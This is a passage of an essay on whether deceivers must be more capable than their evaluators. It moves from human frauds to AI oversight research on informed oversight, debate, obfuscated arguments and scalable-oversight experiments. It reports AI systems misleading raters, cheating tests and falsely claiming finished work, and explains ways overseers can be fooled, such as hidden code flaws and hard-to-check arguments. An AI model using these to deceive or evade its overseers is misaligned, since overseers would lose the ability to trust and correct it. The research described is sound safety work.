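*The Psychology of Scams* (2009), a report by Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, found that victims of ordinary scams often knew more than average about the subject of the scam. It drew on interviews with victims, an analysis of fraudsters' letters and a survey of the public. People with experience of real lotteries seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, for example, and some knowledge of investing seemed to have the same effect. Victims also reported thinking harder about the offers than other people did. These findings suggest that scams don't work only on careless or unintelligent people.

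In an American survey described in *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006), the Consumer Fraud Research Group also found that victims of investment fraud did better than non-victims on questions about financial matters. The group studied recordings of fraudsters' phone calls as well. The callers asked about each person's life and worries, then tailored the pitch to the answers.

The two reports don't show that knowledge makes people gullible. People who invest know more about investing, but they also have more money to lose and get more calls from people selling fake investments. A person with no savings who ignores the stock market may never have to judge a fraudulent offer. To find out whether knowledge helps, researchers would have to make the same offer to people who differ only in what they know, and neither report did that. Overconfidence may also play a part, since someone who has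 bought shares successfully may feel able to judge an unfamiliar offer without help.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge helps, but only a little. In *Financial literacy and fraud detection* (2020), Christian Engels, Kamlesh Kumar and Dennis Philip found that people whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were about three percentage points more likely to detect a fraud. If knowledge counts as part of ability, this supports the claim that more able people have a modest advantage in detecting deception, though knowledgeable people can still be defrauded.

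### Did less intelligent people win?

Nobody measured anyone's intelligence in any of the four cases, so the cases can't strictly refute the necessity claim, but they do make it hard to defend. Anyone who defends it must maintain that the two teenagers, or at least Randi, were more intelligent than every member of Phillips's staff, and that the actor or his coaches were more intelligent than all 55 of Fox's listeners. Both could be true, but the only evidence for either is that the deceptions worked, and using that as evidence would assume the claim itself.

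Project Alpha also allows a rough comparison, because mostly the same laboratory team tested the same teenagers before and after August 1981. The teenagers produced impressive results before that date and nothing after it. Nobody had become more or less intelligent in between, so the difference must have come from the procedure or from the teenagers' willingness to cheat. The SEC's failure is similar, because the same examiners would have had a very different investigation with one set of depository records.

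We can't tell from these cases how often such deceptions succeed. Most failed frauds leave little trace, as when a dealer glances at a forged painting and declines it, or an investor hangs up. Ten famous successes could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000. Deceptions that nobody ever discovers are also missing from the record. A forged Vermeer still hanging in a museum, for example, would be counted as genuine. The famous cases are therefore deceptions that worked for a while and then came to light.

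A simple check could have exposed each of these deceptions, but only if someone carried it out. The depository's records would have contradicted Madoff's statements, chemists could identify van Meegeren's resin, and the spoons stopped bending under proper controls. Only the laboratory ended its own deception by checking, and it did so after a conjuror had told it what to check. Madoff and van Meegeren both confessed under pressure that had nothing to do with the experts they had fooled, and Madoff's confession came at least 16 years after the first complaint about his scheme.

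### Conditions that favour a deceiver

In all four cases, the deceiver had private information. Madoff knew that there were no trades, and van Meegeren knew how old the painting was. This advantage shrinks as soon as the target has another source of information, so it matters who has access to the records. Madoff's client funds and their auditors had no legal right to the trade data that would have exposed him, so only the regulators and the bodies that held the data could have checked his reported trades against it.

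Deceivers also had some choice of the area in which experts would judge them. Van Meegeren picked a part of Vermeer's career that offered almost nothing to compare his painting to, and Naftulin's team picked a subject that their audiences had never studied. When SEC examiners became curious about Madoff's options, he told them he no longer used any and said he traded shares in Europe, where they were less likely to look. A deceiver needs competence in only one of the areas they might choose, whereas the target needs it in all of them.

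This is why specialised skill is so useful to deceivers. Conjuring, forging and lecturing with confidence are narrow abilities, and the targets' expertise, though often real, was slightly different from what they needed to spot the deception. Phillips, for example, knew physics but needed to know sleight of hand. A simple remedy is to bring in someone with the deceiver's skill. In 1983 Krippner, as president of the Parapsychological Association, got its members to approve a resolution that researchers studying psychic powers should work with a magician.

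The targets also had *reasons to believe*. Some were bad, like wanting to discover a Vermeer or having a laboratory whose purpose was to find psychic effects. Others were sensible. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, and very few prominent brokers run Ponzi schemes. Most lecturers with long publication lists know their subject. Believing such people is usually right, as truth-default theory would predict, and a deceiver can exploit that by looking like one of them.

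Finally, *verification was burdensome or neglected*. The burden was often small compared with the losses, but it fell on whoever would have had to check. An examiner who sent for the trading data would have spent weeks reading it, and one who contacted Madoff's clients thought he might end up in court. If the check found nothing, the examiner would have had little to show for it. Kotz found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had let Madoff off because of a personal connection.

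Neglect also gets worse over time, because people treat an inadequate check as a proper one. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him, and some took this as proof that he was honest. Similarly, once experts had accepted Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* as a Vermeer, they could compare his later forgeries with it, and the style matched.

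## Can a weaker party fool a stronger one in principle?

People can always argue about who was more intelligent in a real fraud, but mathematical examples specify exactly what each party knows and how much it can compute. In some examples, a weak agent does something that a far stronger evaluator can't detect, while in others a weak judge catches a liar with unlimited computing power.

### The informed oversight problem

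The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the *informed oversight problem*. An evaluator trains an agent by scoring its work, and she wants her scores to reflect everything the agent knows about how good that work is. In his example, the work is meant to be original art. Suppose the agent has seen a million pictures and slightly alters an obscure one. The evaluator would recognise the plagiarism if she saw the two pictures together, but she doesn't know which original to look for. She might have to search through a million pictures to find the one the agent remembered. If training strengthens the copying because she keeps mistaking copies for originals, the agent deceives her without intending to.

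The LessWrong user jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, puts this more formally. Scoring works as intended if the agent can't predict any mistakes in the scores, because then the best way to score well is to do good work. Even an evaluator smarter than the agent can't guarantee that the agent won't predict mistakes, since the agent may have had thoughts while producing the work that the evaluator never had.

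One of jessicat's examples uses a *hash function*, which turns any string of digits into a scrambled string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 ones and zeros. A laptop can compute a hash in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the string that produced it. Cryptographers use the term *one-way function* for a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

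Suppose the evaluator wants a random string of 256 bits that is not the hash of a string made up of 111 and then 128 more bits. An honest agent tosses a coin 256 times and writes down the results. A dishonest agent tosses it 128 times, puts 111 in front of the results, and uses a laptop to compute the hash, which it hands over. Both strings look random. The evaluator could hash every possible starting string and compare, but there are 2<sup>128</sup> of them, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years.

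The evaluator knows the agent may be cheating and checks for it, but her greater intelligence doesn't help. If 95% of agents are honest, she can reasonably be 95% confident in every string she receives, including those from the cheats. She could protect herself by trusting no agents, but then she couldn't use the honest agents' work.

The problem disappears if she wants the opposite, a string that *is* the hash of something beginning with 111, because the agent can show her the original string and she can hash it herself. An unsigned comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of jessicat's article, points out that when the evaluator wants a string that isn't such a hash, a short proof can show only that a string is bad, not that it is good. The comment makes the same point about another of jessicat's examples, in which an agent must produce cat pictures without hidden messages.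 Plagiarism seems similar, because a single picture can prove only that a work is a copy, not that it is original. Leike's observation that evaluation is often easier than generation fails in cases like these.

### What the hash example assumes

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. They can't exist if P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Anyone can check a proposed starting string by hashing it, so if P = NP, finding one would be quick too.

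P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic analogue of the question. It concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need, and it doesn't settle the original. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't establish that one-way functions exist, because it might show only that some problems are hard in the worst case. A one-way function has to be hard to reverse almost every time. (The example also requires hashes to look random, but cryptographers know how to build a function like that from any one-way function.)

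Many researchers made a similar assumption, that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem grows exponentially in the worst case, but *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that this was found to be wrong in October 2026. This doesn't make SHA-256 reversible, but it is a reason not to treat the hash example as a theorem.

A simpler example needs no assumption about computing. If an agent tosses a coin and hides it, the evaluator can't work out how it landed, however intelligent she is. The hash example also shows that a weak agent may be able to escape detection even when the evaluator has all the evidence. She has a string that completely determines whether the agent cheated, but she can't work out the answer from it.

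### Why Christiano was still hopeful

Christiano was hopeful partly because an evaluator might have access to the agent's reasoning as well as its output. If she could watch the dishonest agent choose a string and hash it, she would know what it had done. jessicat objects that the evaluator would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, which is itself a research problem for current AI systems.

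Christiano also thought a strong evaluator could probably manage a weak agent in practice. This is plausible for plagiarism, since an evaluator with a good enough memory and search engine could compare the work with most of what the agent had seen. It is less plausible for hashes, where the evaluator would need vastly more computing power than the agent or a new mathematical discovery.

*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, by Saunders, builds on another of Christiano's ideas, which is to reward the agent for explaining its work as well as for the work itself. An agent that admits to copying gets a lower score for the picture, so it has a reason to hide the copying. Saunders proposes that the evaluator score each picture before reading the explanation, then add a reward for anything new the explanation teaches her. An agent that copies a picture and admits it would get both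 rewards the first time. After that, she would recognize the trick and give it a lower score, so the agent would do best to reveal each trick once and then stop using it.

Saunders notes that agents may learn a trick well before they can explain it, and that the plan fails if an explanation doesn't help the evaluator recognise the next case. The hash example seems to fit, because a confession would tell the evaluator exactly how the agent made one bad string but wouldn't help her recognise the next one.

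### How a weak judge can catch a liar

In the next example, the judge holds the secret. A *graph* is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same, or *isomorphic*, if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. For example, six dots joined in a ring and six dots joined as two separate triangles are different graphs, although both have six lines and two lines at every dot.

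Anyone can see this with six dots, but it can be much harder with thousands. If two graphs are the same, a more capable party, called the *prover*, can convince the judge by showing her how to rename the dots. It is less obvious how to convince her that they are different. According to the University of Washington lecture notes *Interactive Proofs*, nobody knows whether there is always a short written proof. But the judge can find out by asking questions:

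1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She randomly renames its dots and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She repeats this with a new coin toss each time, and rejects the prover's claim after a single wrong answer.

If one graph is a ring and the other is two triangles, the prover can follow the lines from any dot and see whether they return after six steps or three, so it will always answer correctly. But if both graphs are really rings, the judge shows the prover a randomly labelled ring whichever one she chose. Nothing in that ring depends on her coin toss, so the prover has exactly a 50% chance of answering correctly, however intelligent it is. Its chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. In a version from MIT OpenCourseWare, a professor tests his students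 100 times, which makes their chance of fooling him less than one in a billion billion billion.

The judge only has to toss a coin, rename some dots and keep the result of the toss secret. She doesn't need to be able to compare the graphs herself. If the prover could see the coin, it could lie and still pass every round. The method resembles the strategic use of evidence in police interviews, except that the judge creates her own private evidence and can calculate how likely a liar is to get past it.

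This is an example of an *interactive proof*, an exchange in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a judge with limited power. An honest prover can convince her of true statements, but a dishonest one has only a small chance of convincing her of false ones. Adi Shamir, building on work by others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. One such problem is working out who would win a game of Go with perfect play, if the number of moves is limited.

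### What a second AI adds

Interactive proofs work for problems that can be stated exactly in mathematics, but most questions about an AI system's work can't be. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that might apply more widely. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving and his colleagues hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy, but they stress that only experiments can show whether this is true.

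Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. In a simple example, Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below 16. The right answer is six, but Alice says seven. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob says the second number is wrong. Alice splits it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. She then says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the last claim, so Alice has to name a prime, and she chooses 15. The judge knows that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

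The judge did some addition and checked one number. For a range of about a million numbers, Alice would have to split her claim only 20 times. If her total is false, her claim about at least one half must also be false, so she will be caught however clever she is, provided that Bob can identify a false half each time.

In theory, debate works for every problem in PSPACE, as do interactive proofs with a single prover. Debate's advantage is that the judge only has to settle the last small disagreement, which could be about a fact or a line of code rather than a formula. The judge may also have very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs.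 For a computation of about a million steps, the judge has to read only 23 bits.

### Obfuscated arguments

These results assume that Bob can always find Alice's mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

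Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers chose to be extremely hard to factor. The honest debater can show that it isn't prime, because quick tests can establish this without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks some number *X*, and claims that it has no prime factors below *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could find the factors by repeating the process with smaller and smaller ranges.

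The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge may not be able to tell the two apart. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form, but they couldn't find a similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

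The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the mistake is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which the debater repeatedly picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After enough steps, some of the claims will probably be false, and finding out which may take a lot of work. So a liar can win without being smarter than the opponent or the judge, because making this kind of argument is much easier than checking it.

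Better rules can prevent some other tricks. For example, a debater can make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever is convenient. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued, which is impossible with a human suspect. But questioning a copy doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

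Later work has reduced the problem. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater can win with a limited amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be too long for an AI to write out, even when its own reasoning was short.

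*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes what Bob has to do. Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of her claims a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably say which estimate to correct, and she loses. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses.

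Under this protocol, though, an honest Alice can lose if her argument is too delicate. Suppose a correct argument needs 100 independent steps to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the whole argument is about 90% likely, but if Bob rates each step at 99%, he will rate the whole argument at about 37%. The protocol only guarantees that an honest Alice can win if she can find a *stable* argument, one that small changes like this wouldn't overturn. Otherwise it rejects what she says, which is safe but not very helpful. The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

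### Secrets, costs and rules

Intelligence alone doesn't determine who can deceive whom in any of these examples. The dishonest agent succeeds with its hash because it knows the starting string, and the judge catches the prover because she knows how her coin landed. The results would be reversed if the agent had to show its starting string or the prover could see the coin. The difficulty of checking also matters. An evaluator who could try all 2<sup>128</sup> strings would catch the agent, and a debater who could easily find the false step would defeat an obfuscated argument.

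The rules of the interaction also matter. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, which had to decide what the digit was. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, but 74.4% of the time when the liar did not. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that, for the same gap in ability between the AI and its overseer, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in three other games.

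If one-way functions exist, the hash example refutes the general claim that a deceiver must be more capable than its evaluator, since a much less capable agent can cheat an evaluator who is looking for exactly that kind of cheating. The example doesn't show that real deceptions often work this way. A plagiarist may leave clues that a good hash doesn't, such as an odd signature in the corner or suspiciously good work in one style.

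The results that favour the judge are harder to apply, because all their conditions have to hold. The theorems assume a judge who answers the final question correctly, but Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a true answer because it conflicts with what they already believe. In a debate about a long mathematical proof, the last disagreement might also involve concepts the judge has never heard of.

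Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge's decision, but that depends on what they are judging. Bond and DePaulo's judges believed slightly more than half of all lies, so a large group would usually vote to believe a typical lie. The size of the majority wouldn't help much either, because it would depend more on how credible the speaker seemed than on whether they were lying. Judges in a debate assess arguments rather than people, and may do better, but adding judges won't correct a mistake that most of them make.

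The debaters may also share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods may make more similar errors than different people would. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, Bob may miss the same flaw Alice did, and the judge won't hear about it.

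## Have AI systems deceived judges more capable than themselves?

AI systems have misled people who were more capable than they were. The clearest cases didn't require a clever system, because training had favoured whatever the judges failed to catch, much as natural selection can favour plants that deceive animals.

### Deception by selection

Rice farmers who weeded their fields by hand accidentally bred a weed that looks like rice. Barnyard grass usually sprawls and has a reddish base, but the form that grows in many paddies stands upright and green like a rice seedling. Farmers pulled up the seedlings they recognised as weeds, while those that looked most like rice survived and set seed, so later generations looked even more like rice. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. In 2019 Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues found signs of this selection in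 the genomes of barnyard grass from China.

This is deception under the definition used here, since the plants look like rice because that appearance fools farmers. It is a better counterexample to the necessity claim than the butterfly that fools birds, because farmers inspect their fields for weeds like this. A defender of the claim can reply that farmers have only a moment for each seedling. Anyone who looked closely could tell the plants apart, because rice has a small flap where the leaf blade meets the stem and barnyard grass doesn't. But if barnyard grass can fool a hurried farmer, greater intelligence protects people only when they have time to use it.

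Training can preserve bad outputs that raters mistake for good ones, just as weeding leaves behind weeds that look like the crop. The system only has to be capable of producing such outputs, because the training process finds them. More discerning raters would let fewer bad outputs through, but the ones that remained would be harder to tell from good ones.

A system's general abilities don't show which outputs its training happened to reinforce. Evaluators therefore can't use the claim that an AI must be smarter than them to deceive them if the claim is defended by attributing the intelligence to the training process, with its millions of trials, rather than to the system.

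A well-known case comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were developing a way to train AI systems from human judgments. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. A second program learned to predict their choices and rewarded the robot for behavior it predicted they would prefer. When the goal was to grasp a ball, the robot's hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball when it wasn't touching it.

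The program that moved the hand almost certainly had no concept of a camera or a person, and every rater was far more intelligent than it was. But the raters saw the scene from a single angle, which made distance hard to judge, and the hand fooled them for a while. The researchers, who may have looked at its behaviour more carefully, noticed the problem and fixed it by adding lines to the scene that showed depth.

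A comment on the online essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a similar possibility in AI evaluation. If developers train a system to report on its own activity, and raters consistently prefer polite reports, the system might end up writing reports so smooth that raters have trouble spotting signs of misbehaviour, without planning to hide anything. The essay defines deception as *knowingly* misleading someone, so neither this system nor the robot hand would qualify, though the raters would be just as wrong about what the system was doing.

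### Small models and hurried evaluators

Evaluators can also reward written answers for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with stories and computer programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training language models to give answers that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a *reward model* to imitate human ratings and use its scores instead.

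The researchers trained two models that were small even then, with about 7 billion parameters each. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

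The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

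| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one of the story experiments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

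The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. But these programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but tended to fail the students' tests immediately. On the stories, the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less.

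This is strong evidence against the necessity claim as it applies to evaluators in a hurry. By almost any measure, the evaluators were more generally intelligent than a 7-billion-parameter model. They also knew that answers might be wrong and had been hired to identify the wrong ones. But they had only three minutes, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They had to trust the model's argument or look for a relevant passage, and the model could quote a misleading one. Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable evaluators, so their results don't test the advantage claim.

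### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it never gave the stories to the reward models. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training rewarded it for answers that sounded correct. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

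The critics then reran one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward by becoming less correct. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. The original researchers told the critics they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack time to check everything. The critics reply that the paper never mentions these limits, and that developers would normally try to fix them.

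The critics are right that this experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. But they accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they ran only small checks on the programming task. For that task, the training code truncated about a third of the training prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

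These flaws matter less for the claim that an AI must be smarter than its evaluators to deceive them, because despite its odd training, the model persuaded people who could see the whole story. If anything, the flaws make the example stronger, since a model that had learned mostly from the first tenth of each story was both less intelligent and less informed than its evaluators. It persuaded them because it could make up a plausible argument in a few seconds, and they didn't have enough time to check it.

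Another result suggests that a model's training reward matters more than its capability. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models' remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

### Where the errors go

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn that the same pressure could affect AI systems that do alignment research. They argue, without an experiment, that training leaves in place the errors reviewers miss. An example with made-up numbers illustrates how this could happen.

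Suppose a system's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 of the 100. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would find about 9 of these 26, so their detection rate would fall from 74% to about 35%, although neither they nor the remaining errors have changed.

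In this example, the work has also improved, since fewer errors get past the reviewers (17, down from 26). So concentrating the errors isn't harmful by itself. It becomes dangerous if reviewers take a clean review as a sign that the work is sound, as they reasonably could have done before training. It is worse if training creates new subtle errors as well as removing obvious ones. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. They measured approval of wrong outputs only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and on those problems the errors became more convincing without becoming rarer.

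Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a system designing a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the name. Reviewers may miss such mistakes even when the fix is simple. They may also have to work quickly, because AI systems can produce research much faster than people can read it.

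According to the paper, many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But evaluators can tell that a claim to have done an impossible task is false without inspecting the code. A similar claim about an ordinary task might take hours to check, so these figures don't show how often evaluators would catch it.

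### Passing for human

The oldest test of whether a machine can mislead people is the Turing test, which doesn't depend on training. A person exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version in which people messaged both at once for five minutes.

One of the machines was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It looks for keywords and uses fixed rules to turn what someone types into a question or a stock reply. It can't reason or learn, and is less intelligent than any person who could take the test. Judges still chose it as the human 23% of the time.

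Some of them were surely guessing. If every judge either knew which was which or guessed at random, 46% must have guessed. That would be a poor result, but it wouldn't mean that ELIZA had deceived them. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, some judges said they took ELIZA for an uncooperative person because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI system. Those judges did form a false belief, partly because of ELIZA's lack of ability.

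GPT-4.5, then a new OpenAI model, passed as human 73% of the time when instructed to play a particular kind of young person. Judges chose it more often than the real people, so guessing can't explain the result. GPT-4.5 clearly deceived people, but it may not have been less intelligent than its judges, since it probably knew more than they did and reasoned worse about some things. Neither it nor ELIZA is therefore a clear case of an AI deceiving more capable judges, because ELIZA, though clearly the weaker party, may not have deceived many people.

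Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed only 36% of the time. A few paragraphs of advice from the researchers doubled its success without making it more intelligent, so someone who judged the risk from the model's general ability alone would have missed this effect.

Passing as human is also a narrow form of deception. The machine has to support only one false claim, and the judge has no records to check. Small talk, slang and spelling mistakes help with this, but they would not help a system pass off a faulty experiment as sound to an evaluator who can inspect the data. Conversely, a system could write very misleading research reports while everyone knows it is a machine. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that language models now routinely pass casual versions of the test, but that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

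### Changing the ability of both sides

Testing the advantage claim requires pairing many deceivers with many judges and comparing the results. Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues did this with language models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had up to 15 models, the strongest a version of GPT-4o, play against each other in several games.

They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They also gave each model separate ratings for how well it deceived and how well it caught deceivers in each game. These are Elo ratings, which chess players also use, and they translate into chances of winning:

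chance that the deceiver wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(J − D)/400</sup>)

Here D is the deceiver's rating in the game and J is the judge's. A deceiver rated 200 points below the judge should win about 24% of the time, an equally rated one 50%, and one rated 200 points above about 76%. The formula never gives a weaker deceiver a zero chance, so using it assumes that the strict necessity claim is false. The experiment can still show how much general ability improves each side's rating.

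In *Mafia*, one player is secretly the mafia and the other five are villagers. The mafia kills a villager each night. Each day the survivors talk and vote to remove someone, and the villagers win if they remove the mafia before only one villager is left. The players can be subtle. In one game, a villager describes how she would behave if she were the mafia and challenges another player to say what they would do differently. That player, who is the mafia, replies that the question is a trap because any different answer would look suspicious. Another villager finds this a valid concern.

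More capable models were better in both roles, but extra ability improved the villagers' ratings more than the mafia's. This supports the advantage claim, but it also means that who wins depends on both sides' overall level of general ability, as well as the gap between them. Suppose that 100 points of general ability added 60 points to a model's skill as a villager and 30 to its skill as the mafia. If both sides gained 100 points, the gap in general ability would stay the same, but the villagers would win more often.

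The estimate for a much stronger deceiver is less reliable. If the mafia's general rating were 400 points above the villagers', the fitted lines imply that the mafia would win about 86% of games. But the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Villagers who voted at random would win about 38% of games that began with a day, or 47% of games that began with a night. For villagers to win only 14%, the mafia would have to steer their votes towards innocent players. The mafia might manage this, but we can't infer that it would from lines fitted to weaker models.

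The same calculation shows that a win in *Mafia* isn't always a successful deception. A mafia player who said nothing could win more than half of its games against villagers who voted at random.

### Debates and hidden flaws

The study also tested debate, with three rounds of argument and a judge who couldn't see the source material. The deceiver won if the judge picked the wrong answer. More capable judges did better, but being more capable didn't help debaters mislead them. This held across four sets of questions, though the study used only 20 from each.

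A weak liar did about as well as a strong one against the same judge, possibly because the same model argued for both answers in each debate. A more capable model would be a better liar but also a better opponent for the liar, so the two improvements may have cancelled out. The result is encouraging for debate as a way of checking AI systems, but it doesn't refute the half of the advantage claim that concerns the liar's ability, because a strong liar may still do better than a weak one when nobody argues back. The study's estimated success rate for a judge 400 points below the debaters is also only 51.7%, slightly above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

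In another game, the deceiver had to hide a flaw in a working computer program so that the program still passed its usual tests but failed on one particular input. A judge then examined the code five times and gave a majority verdict on whether it contained such a flaw. More capable models more often produced a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to go undetected than those of less capable models.

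If this held more widely, evaluators would be wrong to assume that a less capable model's sabotage must be clumsy. They could expect less sabotage, because the model would fail more often at the technical part. But this game used short programs for coding competitions, and models that could barely write a working flaw may have had little ability left to hide it. Today's models are far better programmers.

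All these results also rely on Chatbot Arena ratings, which reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is. A model that is good at pleasing people might also be good at persuading them, which would make general ability seem to matter more for deception than it does. The researchers told the models to deceive, but a model trained to deceive could be much better at it than its general rating suggests.

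### A liar against an honest witness

A smaller version of *Mafia* makes it easier to see whether a lie worked. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), the mafia kills one player on the first night while a detective learns who the mafia is. This leaves the mafia, the detective and a villager, who must decide which of the other two to believe. The researchers changed the model in one role at a time and ran 100 games for each combination.

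An honest detective played by GPT-5 Mini won 59 games when Mistral 7B, a small model, played both the liar and the villager, and 95 when Grok 3 Mini played both. The liar and the villager were equally capable in each case, but the liar's success rate fell from 41% to 5%. This fits the pattern in the larger study, where ability helped judges more than deceivers.

The trend isn't smooth, however. With GPT-5 Mini as the liar and the villager, the detective won only 72 games, and GPT-5 Mini is hardly a weaker model than Grok 3 Mini. The Mistral result is also weak evidence of skill in lying. A villager who guessed at random would believe the detective about half the time, so Mistral's liar may have succeeded mainly because Mistral's villager was poor at telling who was honest.

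### Making a lie sound true

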